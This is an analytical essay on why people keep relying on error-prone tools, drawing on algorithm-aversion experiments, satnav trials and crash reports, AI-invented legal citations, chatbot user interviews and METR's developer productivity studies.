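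Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, each worth 50 cents if the tool succeeded. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Because the bid affected whether they got to use the tool but not the price, participants had no reason to bid more or less than they thought the chance was worth.

People bid an average of 27 cents to use the tool after it made one error in the demonstration (a 10% error rate), 24 after three (30%) and 21 after five (50%). If the tool succeeded as often for participants as it had in the demonstration, a chance to use it was worth 45, 35 and 25 cents respectively. Between one error and five, bids therefore fell by only 6 cents, while the value of using the tool fell by 20.

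By this measure, people undervalued the good tool far more than the bad one. Bids may have been low because participants had to write their own instructions and doubted they could, or because some disliked gambling. But even participants who had seen the tool fail half the time continued to pay for it, and neither explanation easily accounts for why bids responded so little to the error rate.

#### Errors on easy and hard tasks

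Anthis and colleagues expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones, because a tool that fails at simple things and succeeds at difficult ones seems unpredictable. The average bid was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

Predictability may matter more than resemblance to human ability. A calculator is nothing like a person, but people know what it can do. In the experiment, people could easily learn where the tool failed under either pattern of errors, because the diagrams appeared in order of difficulty and all the errors fell at one end. Testing this explanation would require comparing visible patterns with hidden ones, as Anthis and colleagues propose to do.

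Another possible explanation is that the bids missed a real change in attitude, since errors on easy tasks lowered people's general expectations of AI more than errors on hard tasks did. Among people who rarely read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five errors on easy tasks bid less than those who saw five on hard tasks, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. The average could also hide a sensible adjustment. Someone who learns that a tool fails on simple diagrams might bid less for those and more for complex ones, leaving the average bid unchanged.

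### Why people stay or leave

People abandon a tool in some experiments and keep using it in others. Researchers have varied several conditions that might explain the difference. The table separates these conditions from those that others have only inferred.

| Condition | Varied directly? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the tool's results | yes, by Dietvorst and colleagues | fewer people choose the tool |
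| Control over the output | yes, by Dietvorst and colleagues | more people choose it |
| Confidence in the alternative | yes, indirectly, through the bonus rule | fewer choose the tool when sure of themselves |
| Number of errors | yes, by Anthis and colleagues | lower bids after more errors |
| Early or late errors | yes, by Kahr and colleagues | reliance falls only after early errors |
| Severity of errors | yes, by Freel and colleagues | lower stated trust; no measure of behaviour |
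| Personal benefit from the tool | no | inferred from comparing experiments |

Control over the output has the best support, because it had a large effect on a real choice and an independent replication found the same effect. It may also explain much of the difference between people's behavior in the laboratory and in everyday life. A driver can ignore a suggested turn and a chatbot user can edit a paragraph, and few ordinary tools require the all-or-nothing commitment that drove people away in 2015. Applying the finding to everyday life is an inference, since nobody in these experiments used their own navigation app or chatbot.

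Feedback can make people rely on a tool more or less. In the forecasting experiments, it exposed errors and made people turn away, much as it reduced the influence of the always-wrong adviser in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. But the group whose colour-matching aid improved might have regained trust if feedback had shown them the improvement. According to *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic* (2025), a study of forecasting, showing people how accurate the algorithmic and human forecasts are can eliminate the effects of feedback. People may overreact to individual errors partly because they have no summary of overall accuracy.

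People also respond to what they expect of a tool. In *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025), which reports five experiments with 1,167 participants, people used algorithms more when they were labelled as learning. This fits the 2015 experiments, whose participants thought humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes. Users who expect a chatbot's next version to be better may forgive its errors for the same reason. In that case they are counting on future performance, and the chatbot's present usefulness may not outweigh its errors.

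The evidence on alternatives is more limited. In one of the 2015 experiments, the researchers paid some people for forecasts within 20 percentiles of the truth, an easier target than the usual five. These people felt more confident in their own forecasts, no less confident in the model's, and chose the model less often. Lee and Moray's plant operators made the same kind of choice. People were also more willing to bet on the model when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts rather than their own, but those results come from separate experiments. Nobody gave some participants a good alternative and others a poor one while keeping the tool the same.

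#### When accuracy is the only benefit

In the 2015 experiments, choosing the model saved participants no work, because they had to enter their own forecasts either way. Choosing it earned them an average of 40 cents more over ten forecasts in the first experiment and 17 to 20 cents more for the single forecast in the airline experiments. The model's only benefit was accuracy, so each error weakened the reason for using it.

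If a chatbot drafts a letter in seconds but makes an error, the user loses little of the time saved. People could therefore turn away from the forecasting model and stay with the chatbot while judging both by whether the tool still seems worth having. This would reconcile the two sets of findings, but it needs its own test because it would make the usefulness explanation predict abandonment wherever researchers have already found it.

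A small change to the bidding experiment could test the usefulness explanation. Every participant stood to gain the same 50 cents from a successful diagram. If some also had to draw the diagram by hand whenever they failed to buy the tool, they would have more to gain from it at the same error rate. The usefulness explanation predicts that they would bid more after seeing the same errors. If their bids also fell less with each additional error, this would show that benefit makes people more tolerant of errors as well as more willing to pay.

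## Field trials and incident reports

Two early trials of in-car navigation followed drivers on their everyday journeys and so covered all the minor errors that came up. Incident reports cover only cases where someone accepted a wrong or misleading output and the result was serious enough to reach a court, a coroner or a newspaper.

### Two road trials

Bonsall and Joint (1991), in *Driver Compliance with Route Guidance Advice*, surveyed drivers who had route-guidance equipment in their cars as part of the LISB trial in Berlin. The drivers were highly committed to the trial but used the equipment less as time went on. On regular journeys they often ignored its advice because they thought little of the routes it recommended. When looking for a new destination or driving in an unfamiliar area, they used it much more and thought much better of it.

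Drivers in the Berlin trial relied on the equipment more in unfamiliar areas, as the usefulness explanation predicts. Ratings in the Seattle simulator had shown a similar difference, but the Berlin drivers were making real journeys. They may have relied on the equipment more in unfamiliar areas because they forgave its errors there, or because they didn't notice them. A driver who knows the area can see that a recommended route is slow, but in an unfamiliar area the same route looks fine because she never learns what the better one was.

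Bonsall and Joint also analysed decisions that people made in a route-guidance simulator called IGOR. The better the advice was by objective measures, the more likely people were to accept it, so much of the acceptance in the simulator needs no special explanation. Acceptance also depended on how well people knew the road network, how reliable earlier advice had been and whether anything else supported the advice, such as a road that pointed towards the destination, an absence of congestion or the behaviour of other drivers. Comparing advice with such cues is a quick way to check it.

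#### A month with TetraStar

For *Driver Response to the TetraStar Navigation Assistance System by Age and Sex* (1997), Kostyniuk, Eby and colleagues lent each of 60 drivers in Oakland County, Michigan, a car with a TetraStar navigation unit for 28 days. The unit located the car by satellite and gave turn-by-turn directions by voice and on a small screen, but took no account of traffic. The drivers logged every trip, noting whether they had used the unit and anything unusual that happened.

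The drivers used the unit on 85.6% of their trips. The weekly figures work out to 89% for the first week and between 83% and 85% for each of the others. That decline is much smaller than the word "novelty" might suggest, although the drivers also made more trips in the first week to try the unit out.

The drivers noticed errors, and 237 of the 390 comments in the logs described problems, or about four per driver. The navigation unit lost its satellite signal, chose routes the driver disagreed with, failed to switch on in cold weather, had mistakes in its map or gave wrong instructions for U-turns. Some complaints were unjustified, since a few drivers followed a route they disagreed with and found it better than their own.

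Women aged 30 to 64 recorded 27 complaints about lost satellite signals, the most of any group, and used the unit on the largest share of their trips, about 94%. The errors may not have put them off, but people who use a device more also see it fail more, and in a group of ten, one car with poor reception could have produced many of the complaints.

The drivers continued to use the unit on most trips but rejected a good deal of its advice. When asked how often they followed its turn recommendations, they gave an average answer of about 5 on a scale where 4 meant half the time and 7 meant always. (Kostyniuk and colleagues describe this as two-thirds of the time in one chapter and half in another.) They most often ignored a recommended turn because they knew a faster route.

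The usefulness explanation doesn't fully account for these results. The drivers rated a system like TetraStar at nearly 7 out of 7 for business trips and holidays out of town, but only about 4.4 for local driving. The loan agreement barred them from long trips, so they drove almost entirely locally, yet they still used the unit most of the time. Part of the reason must be that Kostyniuk and colleagues had lent them a car to find out how they used the unit, and people who have agreed to test something tend to switch it on.

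All 60 drivers had earlier spent a month with a different unit, Ali-Scout, which was designed to take traffic into account. Overall, 98% said they preferred TetraStar, and the reason they gave most often was that it navigated more accurately. People therefore seem willing to leave a tool that errs more when another does the same job. This is consistent with the usefulness explanation, because a driver who switches navigation units gives up very little.

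The daily logs recorded both errors and use, so they could show whether a driver switched the unit on for the next trip after it misled her. The published figures don't show this because they group trips by week, age and sex.

### Errors that drivers work around

In *The Normal Natural Troubles of Driving with GPS* (2012), Brown and Laurier studied drivers' daily use of in-car navigation through observation and interviews. They found five kinds of "normal trouble". *Understanding “Death by GPS”* (Lin, Kuehl and colleagues, 2017) lists these as problems with destinations, routes, maps and sensors, the timing of instructions, and the inflexibility of the device. Drivers wanted more choice of route than they got. They also left the planned route on purpose, and the devices adapted badly when they did.

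Drivers who expect these problems can allow for them, as operators in Lee and See's account learn to accommodate a known fault, and still get most of the benefit. The TetraStar drivers did something similar when they took short cuts or made unplanned stops. In about 12% of their log comments, they noted that the unit had correctly recalculated the route after the car left it. Recalculation gives drivers the kind of control that made people more willing to use an imperfect model in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments.

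### Deaths and strandings

Lin and colleagues studied cases where drivers failed to work around an error. They asked police departments and road safety agencies for a database of catastrophic incidents involving navigation devices and found that none existed. So they borrowed a method from public health research and searched a news archive for English-language stories published from 2010 onwards. They found 408 relevant articles. After removing opinion columns and repeat accounts of the same event, they had reports of 158 separate incidents.

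Two researchers trained in both geography and computer science then classified each incident by type, seriousness, weather, road surface and technical cause. To test the classification, both coded the same 40 articles. Their agreement ranged from 0.69 to 0.95 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is perfect.

Ninety of the incidents were crashes. In another 31, a vehicle got stuck or stranded, in 25 the driver made a long detour, in seven someone drove on the wrong side of the road, and in five someone trespassed. Fifty-two people died, but more than half of the incidents involved no death or serious injury. In one of these, skiers bound for the Alpine resort of La Plagne arrived in Plagne, a town 715 kilometres away.

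The news stories gave enough detail to identify a technical cause in 120 incidents. In 64 of these (53%), the map's information about a road's properties was missing or incorrect. The problem was the road's width, surface or other physical character in 30 incidents and its clearance height in 17. If the map shows where a road runs but not that it is unpaved or passes under a low bridge, the device can direct drivers onto a road that is unsuitable for their vehicle.

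Drivers get little warning of such errors, because a road with missing data looks like any other road on the screen. Lin and colleagues found no incidents caused by the device's failure to adapt to a deliberate detour, which was one of the main frustrations for Brown and Laurier's drivers. Drivers may therefore cope well with visible errors but be harmed by hidden ones. This distinction is imprecise, because poor instructions and badly chosen routes appear in both studies, and a driver who looks up in time can see a low bridge or a flooded track.

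#### Short cuts and strangers

In two of the incidents, drivers accepted a route because it promised to save time or distance. A British couple and their children were stranded for four days on a muddy Australian road that they had taken because they thought the device was offering a substantial short cut. A Canadian couple chose the "shortest path" option in rural Nevada and ended up on a little-maintained road. They were stranded for 49 days, and the husband died. These choices fit the usefulness explanation, but nothing in either account indicates that the couples already distrusted the device.

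Of the drivers the coders could identify as local or visiting, 78% were visitors. One woman who drove into a swamp said she didn't know the area, so she "just thought it was okay". Lin and colleagues conclude that visitors run a substantially greater risk than local people, but the figure doesn't establish this, because visitors also use navigation more and nobody counted the journeys that ended safely. If visitors make 78% of all journeys with a navigation device, their risk per journey is the same as local people's.

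Not all of the drivers were relying on the device's directions. Distraction played a part in 21 of the deadly incidents, and in five of these the driver was using a feature that wasn't essential to following the route. One killed a cyclist while zooming in on the map. Such deaths belong in a study of navigation devices but provide little evidence about how much drivers trust directions.

The reasons drivers give after an accident may also be unreliable. Police caught a man driving the wrong way along an Australian highway for more than ten kilometres. He blamed his navigation device, and he had an obvious motive for doing so. News organisations prefer to report fatal and unusual events. Lin and colleagues also point to an opposite bias, since a death without witnesses may never be connected with the device. Five English-speaking countries produced 97% of the articles.

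The most important gap for the question of known errors is that none of the main coding categories records whether the device had misled the driver before. The 158 may include both drivers who knew it made mistakes and drivers who were using it for the first time.

### The wrong slip road on the A5

In November 2023 a woman using a satnav drove the wrong way down an exit slip road at Little Brickhill, near Milton Keynes, and collided head-on with another car on the A5. The coroner's first report, *Amal Ahmed Prevention of future deaths report* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2023), records that she died at the scene and the other driver died later in hospital.

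In its reply to the coroner, Google (2023) noted that the junction had "No Entry" painted on the road and a red no-entry sign on either side. National Highways, which runs England's main roads, took further measures after the crash, but drivers still frequently made the same mistake. The police and members of the public suspected that spoken satnav directions were confusing drivers.

Apple (2023) reported no fault in its data or routing that would have contributed to the crash, though it added a special voice instruction for the junction. National Highways (2024) drove the route with Google Maps, Apple Maps and Waze, and found no case in which an app directed a driver past the no-entry signs. TomTom (2023) simulated the approach at 30 and 60 miles per hour, and found that its spoken instruction came either just as the car was passing the exit slip road or shortly afterwards, on the bridge.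 A driver who is beside the wrong road when told to turn can easily take the instruction to mean that road.

In May 2024 National Highways put up temporary signs reading "Do not follow Sat Nav". That August the assistant coroner sent a second report, *Tracey Haybittle* (Cummings, 2024), to Apple, Google, TomTom and National Highways. In November Google and Apple agreed to change their directions (ITV, *Apple and Google agree to change sat-nav directions after two killed*, 2024). According to the BBC's *Sat-nav companies make changes after fatal crash*, the changes were to the audio prompts, and TomTom had recently revised its spoken instructions too.

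The routes were correct, but the driver got an instruction at the wrong time and could check it only by glancing at the signs. This case therefore fits poorly into research that sorts outputs into right and wrong.

It also shows how easily a series of incidents can look like persistent reliance on something known to be faulty. Drivers kept entering the slip road after the police, the coroner and the highway authority had learned of the danger, but each driver who turned the wrong way may have been meeting the junction for the first time. Until the signs went up, drivers new to the junction had no warning.

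### Invented citations and quotations

Incidents in which lawyers file invented cases are better documented than those involving drivers, because judges write down what happened. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) recounts the best-known example, from 2023, in which a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for a brief full of court decisions that ChatGPT had made up.

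Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, has kept a database of cases involving AI hallucinations in legal filings since 2025. It held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate tracker for the United Kingdom, which had reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October, according to *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026).

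In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, along with a few in which the use of AI was alleged but unconfirmed. He leaves out fake citations that no court has addressed. His coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain.

The number of new cases is falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By 23 November he had logged 117 in the fourth, a pace that would give about 200 for the full quarter, although late entries could raise that total. He attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools. He also thinks there aren't many cases, all things considered.

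A simple formula shows why the count is hard to interpret:

N = U × p × (1 − d) × r

Here N is the number of recorded cases and U is the number of filings prepared with AI. As before, p is the chance of an error, in this case an invented citation in a draft, and d is the catch rate, the share of those drafts that somebody corrects before filing. The last term, r, is the chance that a court notices the invented citation and writes about it.

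Only N is known, and it fell by 19% between the first and third quarters. If the use of AI grew by 20% over the same months, the chance that any one filing ended up in the database fell by about a third. Charlotin attributes the decline to a fall in p. The same decline would have appeared if lawyers had begun to check more carefully, or if judges had grown tired of writing about the problem. Lawyers could even have checked less, if the models improved by more than enough to make up for it.

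U is certainly large. Hicks cites a survey from the summer of 2026 in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work. Most of what they produced presumably caused no trouble, either because it was right or because someone corrected it, but no database records correct briefs. A count of fake citations also misses subtler failures. Hicks points out that AI can produce arguments that quietly harm the client, which a judge can't discover by looking up a case number.

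Hicks notes that most of the people in Charlotin's database were representing themselves. Such a person may have only one lawsuit in her life and may never have asked a chatbot a legal question before. If so, her invented citation is a first error, and it isn't evidence of what she does once she knows the tool makes things up.

#### Journalists and authors

Publishing has had similar incidents. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* mentions journalists who lost their jobs over AI errors. It also mentions *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI is shaping public discourse, whose author acknowledged that it contained more than half a dozen quotations that AI had invented or misattributed.

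Someone who writes a book on that subject presumably knows that AI invents things, but knowing this in general is weaker than having caught the tool inventing a quotation in one's own draft. Similarly, a driver who has only heard that satnavs make mistakes is less aware of the risk than one whose satnav led them into a dead end yesterday.

Repeat cases are also harder to trace in journalism than in law. Court proceedings are public and lawyers face sanctions for false claims, but a newspaper can correct an article without explaining how the mistake arose. And when an employer dismisses a reporter after the first invented quotation, no one can see whether the reporter would have done it again.

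### Lawyers who did it again

The clearest documented repeat arose from a family dispute over two trusts. McCool (2026) describes it in *Laurie Ibach and Mark Stewart v. Bruce Stewart*, an opinion for the Alabama Supreme Court. The plaintiffs' lawyer filed an opening brief full of false quotations and citations. The other side's reply listed them, including six cases that did not appear to exist.

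In his next brief, the lawyer admitted in a footnote that he had misquoted two articles. He blamed his first use of an AI research tool, accepted responsibility for not checking the originals and promised, "The mistake will not recur." The second and third cases he cited after that promise don't exist, and one was among the six his opponent had already challenged. The brief also contained other invented or misdescribed cases.

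A court dismissed an appeal in a trust dispute because of fake citations and sanctioned a man who had used generative AI to obtain them. He admitted this at a hearing, according to ElderLawAnswers' *Appeal of Trust Dispute Dismissed for Fake AI Citations*.

This case comes close to reliance on a tool after a known error. The lawyer had learned of at least some of the mistakes, and he could have looked the cases up, as his opponent and the court did. Both briefs belonged to the same appeal, so the tool had little time to improve, and it did no better the second time. It is unclear how much he had taken in. His apology covered two articles but none of the missing cases, so he may have read his opponent's list carelessly. He may instead have copied the discredited citation from his earlier brief without consulting the tool again.

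This case is much weaker evidence that usefulness outweighed the errors. A citation is worth checking when c < pdL, and the time AI saved him in drafting isn't part of that inequality. An opponent had just exposed a string of invented citations, so he had reason to think that p was high. L was very large because another mistake could lose the appeal and bring sanctions. Looking up a case takes a few minutes and exposes nearly every one that doesn't exist, so c was small and d was close to 1. On any reasonable estimate he should have checked, so inattention, haste or misplaced trust explains his conduct better than a sensible trade-off does. He may still have hurried to save time, but the opinion contains no evidence of how pressed he was.

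Scientific American reports that in the same week a court sanctioned at least one other lawyer for continuing to file invented material after a warning.

Other cases of repeated errors are weaker evidence that people keep relying on tools they know to be unreliable. The Volokh Conspiracy's *$55K Sanctions Related in Part to AI-Hallucination-Filled Court Filings* (2026) quotes a federal judge's opinion about a lawyer who had put fabricated citations into several filings. The judge recommended that the state bar find him incompetent to practise. Several faulty filings show that a lawyer kept relying on a tool after a known error only if he learned about the first error before he wrote the next filing, and a court may discover a problem some time before it tells him.

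Bloomberg Law's *Bankruptcy Judge Reprimands Ex-Gordon Rees Lawyer for AI Citations* (2025) describes a lawyer who, in the judge's words, "doubled down, tripled down, and quadrupled down" on arguments that her authorities didn't support. Standing by those arguments doesn't necessarily mean she went back to the tool that supplied them. A lawyer who fears sanctions may defend an invented case even if she no longer trusts the chatbot.

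In a third case, three lawyers signed off on a motion with false citations even though their firm had repeatedly warned its staff about AI. The judge disqualified them and cited those warnings as a reason for going beyond a fine, according to Bloomberg Law's *Butler Snow Attorneys Disqualified Over Fake AI Case Citations* (2025). The warnings they ignored were general and did not concern an earlier error of their own.

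All four cases described here in detail come from Alabama courts, which suggests how patchy the record is. Dividing the few clear repeats by 2,334 also wouldn't show how often people reoffend, because many of those in the database had no second case in which to do so. A lawyer who gave up AI after a first sanction, or who now checks every citation, will not appear in the database again, and neither will one who still checks nothing and has been lucky.

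## What users say in surveys and interviews

Court records and news reports show what people did with a faulty tool but seldom why. Interviewers can ask them why, but the answers call for caution because people may not know why they keep using a tool and may overestimate how much it helps them.

### Chatbot users at home

Beacock and colleagues conducted an ethnographic study of 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore between April and July 2025, studying them where they live and work. All of them used a chatbot every day, except for friends and relatives who joined some of the interviews, and 40 of the 51 mainly used ChatGPT.

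Participants first recorded short videos about three experiences with AI that had struck them, good or bad. Researchers then visited them for interviews of about two hours, and often went through their recent AI chats with them. Twelve people did a second interview alongside a friend or relative, whose account could differ from theirs. The researchers also held another round of interviews remotely, asking twelve people whose answers had been especially rich to respond to the study's first hypotheses.

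Participants most often said that AI had made them better able to shape their own lives, which Beacock and colleagues call a gain in *agency*. Some gains were small, such as learning the name of a broken door part from a photograph, while others were large. A woman in Singapore believed that drafting her emails with AI had won her more respect at work and higher pay. People reported gains in getting things done, thinking clearly, handling emotions and dealing with others, and less often in dealing with institutions.

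Rhonda (a pseudonym), a business owner, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors at short notice. She got several messages saying it was nearly finished, but ten hours before the meeting the chatbot failed and she had to make the presentation herself. "I just cannot do this with you right now," she wrote to it. She kept using it, though, because the failure mattered less to her than what she had gained from AI. She said it had helped her recognise the signs of spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult, and had taken her from 60% of her potential to over 80%.

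Rhonda knew about the error, and she had an alternative, since she ended up doing the work by hand. She kept using the chatbot afterward, but it is less clear what for. The benefits she described came largely from its advice about her life, while the failure came when it produced a document. If she kept asking for advice but made her own slides, her reliance had become better calibrated.

An American medical student asked a chatbot for investment advice and realised only after a long exchange that it had invented a key figure. He laughed this off, saying, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place."

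### Gains weighed against errors

Beacock and colleagues conclude from cases like these that participants were weighing the agency they felt they gained against what an error might do to them, rather than really deciding whether to trust a chatbot. A salesman called Teddy said he would take the risk if a wrong answer was unlikely and would do little harm, which is close to comparing B with pL.

Participants described a surge of enthusiasm early on, after which errors made little difference. The researchers contrast this with two assumptions that they trace to 1980s work on simpler machines: that people adopt a machine only if it is reliable, and that trust grows step by step with good performance and is lost through failure. In the researchers' view, participants were judging themselves, and how much more capable they felt, more than the machine.

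This overstates the break with earlier theory. Lee and See already held that workload, effort and self-confidence can affect reliance separately from trust, and perceived usefulness has long predicted which software people use. The interviews add evidence of how broad the benefit is. Rhonda weighed one failed task against months of help with unrelated matters.

#### The argument against overtrust

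Beacock and colleagues also reject "overtrust", the idea that their participants simply trusted AI too much, as the explanation. They argue that a user's prompts affect how the model behaves, and that its responses may in turn change her goals, values and way of thinking. Her decision to keep using the chatbot therefore can't be explained only by a mistaken opinion of it.

They cite others' psychological and philosophical work to support this, but their own interviews did not test it. The idea is also compatible with overtrust, because a chatbot that changes how someone thinks could easily lead them to trust it too much.

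Many participants said they didn't trust AI, but they could still over-rely on it, because overreliance is a matter of behaviour. One participant, a medical student, said he had never trusted the chatbot, yet he kept using a false figure through a long conversation about investing. Overtrust describes another participant, Lila, fairly well. She got stuck asking ChatGPT to revise her work emails over and over because she believed that whatever it wrote was much better than anything she could write.

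The researchers attribute cases like Lila's to low "internal conviction", meaning little confidence in one's own judgement or clarity about what one wants. People with more conviction moved on faster when a chatbot failed. When ChatGPT "got stuck in a groove", Teddy switched to DeepSeek, a Chinese rival, which solved the problem at once. The error did change his behaviour, at least where another tool could do the same job.

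How widely people used AI also depended on how settled their lives were. Angela juggled several jobs, had lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends. She described a chatbot as her nutritionist, advisor and "big sister". Nathan, a teacher with plenty of friends, used one for paperwork and lesson planning. This fits the idea that people rely more on a tool when they have fewer alternatives. However, the comparison doesn't show what they did after an error.

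Isaac, a young man in Singapore's semiconductor industry, often used AI to look things up but felt no gain in agency. Ordinary usefulness was apparently enough for him, which is a problem for the stronger version of the claim.

#### People who had already left

Interviews with only daily users can suggest why some people keep using a chatbot after a serious error, but not how common that is. Suppose a hundred people try a chatbot, each runs into a serious error, and sixty give up. A researcher who recruits only daily users can meet only the other forty, who will all truthfully say that the error didn't stop them. She would hear the same thing if only five had given up.

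Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a small group of leading-edge users and that their method cannot establish cause with certainty. Participants may have overlooked errors because they felt more capable, or they may have kept using AI out of habit and found good reasons for it when an interviewer asked. Some may also have happened to encounter fewer errors, which made them feel more capable and use AI more. The study makes no comparison that would help separate these possibilities, such as how often people with and without gains in agency returned after similar failures.

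The chatbots also changed during the months of use that people described, so people may have kept using them partly because they got better.

Google funded the research, and four of the nine authors worked there. Google sells a chatbot, so it has an interest in finding that errors don't drive customers away. Still, most participants mainly used a competitor's product, and the paper warns that some gains may be illusory or may weaken people's skills. Participants had similar fears. One man who used AI for data analysis had to stop himself from asking it to do a simple sum, and told himself he was "getting dumb". The choice of participants limits the findings more than the funding does, though replication by researchers with no stake in a chatbot would address both problems.

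### Students who trust people but ask AI

A smaller study describes people who rely more on the source they trust less. For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students for 60 to 75 minutes each. The students compared pairs of answers to electrical engineering questions, one from a human source and one from an AI. Some of the answers were deliberately wrong. The students first saw the answers without labels, then with true labels and with swapped labels, in varying order.

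Students said they trusted teaching assistants, who knew the subject and where learners get stuck, but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent or being a nuisance. They used AI even though they thought it tended to make things up and was weak at mathematics. One said, "I use it way more than I probably should." They turned to it because it was always available and nobody would judge them.

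Pal and colleagues conclude that trust depends on how competent a source seems, while reliance depends on social factors such as privacy and ease of access. If so, making a chatbot more accurate might raise students' trust in it without changing how much they use it.

Eight people recruited through class forums and referrals can't establish a general rule. The comparison of written answers tested which explanation students believed, while the evidence about reliance comes from what they said about their habits. Some of those habits are easy to explain, such as that of the student who used AI at two in the morning because she had no other option. The fear of embarrassment is more interesting, because avoiding it is a benefit of using AI that accuracy scores and time savings don't measure. A student who saves no time with a chatbot may still prefer it to admitting to a teacher that she is lost.

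### News readers and convenience

People who get their news through AI give a similar account. *AI Versus Accuracy?* (CJR, 2026), from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, describes two interview studies. Northwestern University researchers interviewed 20 people, all of whom preferred AI to going directly to a news publisher. According to Nick Hagar, who presented the work, the participants knew the answers were "not perfect" but for most purposes found the convenience worth it. The Center for News, Technology, and Innovation interviewed 53 people, who liked being able to tailor information to their interests.

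Part of the attraction was avoiding news websites. Participants in both studies complained about advertisements, paywalls and clutter. They also liked being able to ask follow-up questions, which they couldn't do with an article.

The Northwestern participants said they still went to established outlets for deeper research and for high-stakes stories. A cost-benefit account predicts this, because errors do more harm in those cases. But it is unclear how many participants had themselves noticed a mistake in an AI answer.

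Some users trusted an answer if its citations included a familiar news organisation, often without opening the link. One reasoned that anyone who trusts CNN can trust an AI that cites CNN. That is true only if the AI reports CNN correctly, and chatbots tested by the Tow Center misattributed quotations and made up links. Readers who reason this way may think they are making an informed trade of accuracy for convenience while underestimating how much accuracy they are giving up.

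Wider surveys suggest that such readers are not typical of the public. CJR cites a Reuters Institute report in which, on average, only 12% of people were comfortable with news made entirely by AI. The question was about who produces the news, not whether people would use a chatbot to find it, but the result still suggests that convenience isn't enough for everyone.

### Drivers who overrule their satnavs

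Satellite navigation is a useful comparison because nearly everyone has tried it. In August 2026 the RAC, a British motoring organisation, published a survey of 1,601 drivers in the United Kingdom. According to TaxiPoint's *LOCAL KNOWLEDGE WINS*, 91% used a satnav, most of them only occasionally, while 8% of drivers used one on every journey and another 30% on most.

Among satnav users, 52% said their device didn't always pick up traffic jams, and 44% complained that it sent them down small or narrow roads. Smaller shares said they had nearly been trapped in dead ends that were hard to reverse out of (19%) or had been directed the wrong way along a one-way street (11%).

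Only 9% of drivers don't use a satnav, which limits how many could have given up on one. Users who complained about undetected jams make up about 47% of all drivers. Even if all the non-users had given up for that reason, about 84% of the drivers who had noticed the problem would still be using a satnav. The same calculation is much less informative for the most dangerous error, wrong directions into one-way streets. That error affected about 10% of all drivers, so the calculation shows only that at least slightly more than half of those who noticed it still use a satnav.

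The calculation counts drivers as continuing users even if they open a satnav only twice a year or have switched to a better app. It shows that few drivers reject satnavs altogether, but errors may still change how they use them.

About 89% of drivers said they sometimes ignored the directions they were given, and only 12% said they followed them without question.

Of the drivers who ignored satnav directions to find a quicker way, 84% said it worked. Some probably did save time, since people tend to leave the suggested route where they know the roads. But a driver who takes her own short cut never learns how long the satnav's route would have taken, so it is hard for her to judge whether hers was quicker. She has the same difficulty judging whether the satnav is worth using.

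### Whether the benefit is real

All these accounts depend on users' own sense of how much a tool helps them. METR compared that sense with measured times in the 2025 trial that Qi and Wang cite. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that 16 programmers listed real tasks from software projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. Before each task, they predicted how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

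The programmers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and after the trial they estimated that it had shortened them by 20%. Across the 246 tasks, AI had actually lengthened them by 19%. Outside experts had also predicted that AI would save time, with economists expecting a saving of 39% and machine learning specialists 38%.

The measured times came from the programmers' own reports on each task, and taken together they contradicted the programmers' overall impression. The programmers could tell long tasks from short ones, since their predictions for work with AI correlated at 0.64 with the time it took. But they could not directly compare working with and without AI, because nobody did the same task both ways.

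#### Why the programmers kept using it

These programmers knew the tool made mistakes. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and all of them reported having to modify its code. One spent at least an hour on a problem with AI before throwing the result away and solving it himself. Even so, in screen recordings of tasks where AI was optional, they used it about 84% of the time, and 69% continued using Cursor after the study.

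This is stronger evidence than most interviews can offer, because the errors were obvious, the programmers were skilled enough to work without the tool, and it was slowing them down. But the result doesn't isolate why they kept using it. If they believed that AI saved them a fifth of their time, continuing made sense to them, even though the belief was wrong.

Becker and colleagues doubt that the mistaken belief was the only reason the programmers kept using AI. Some may have accepted slower work because it was easier. One said that working with AI "felt like less effort", although another noticed no difference. The programmers were also paid $150 an hour, so working slowly did not lose them money. If AI reduced their mental effort, that was a real benefit even though it saved no time. The trial did not measure effort well enough to determine how much this contributed to their continued use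 of AI compared with the mistaken belief.

The study gives little basis for generalising the slowdown. It included only 16 programmers, all experts in the large projects they worked on, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%. METR (2025) had more confidence in the conclusion that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up.

#### What later measurements found

AI tools have improved greatly since then. METR began a second trial in August 2025. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) judged its results unreliable because so many programmers did not want to work without AI. Ten programmers from the first trial finished tasks an estimated 18% faster with AI, and 47 new recruits an estimated 4% faster, but both ranges of uncertainty included no effect (METR, 2026).

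The true saving was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and these were probably the tasks where AI helped most. One compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Some people turned down paid work because they would have to do half of it without AI, although METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have put them off. The recruiting therefore left out the people least willing to work without AI, whereas recruiting for Beacock and colleagues' interviews left out people who had given up on it.

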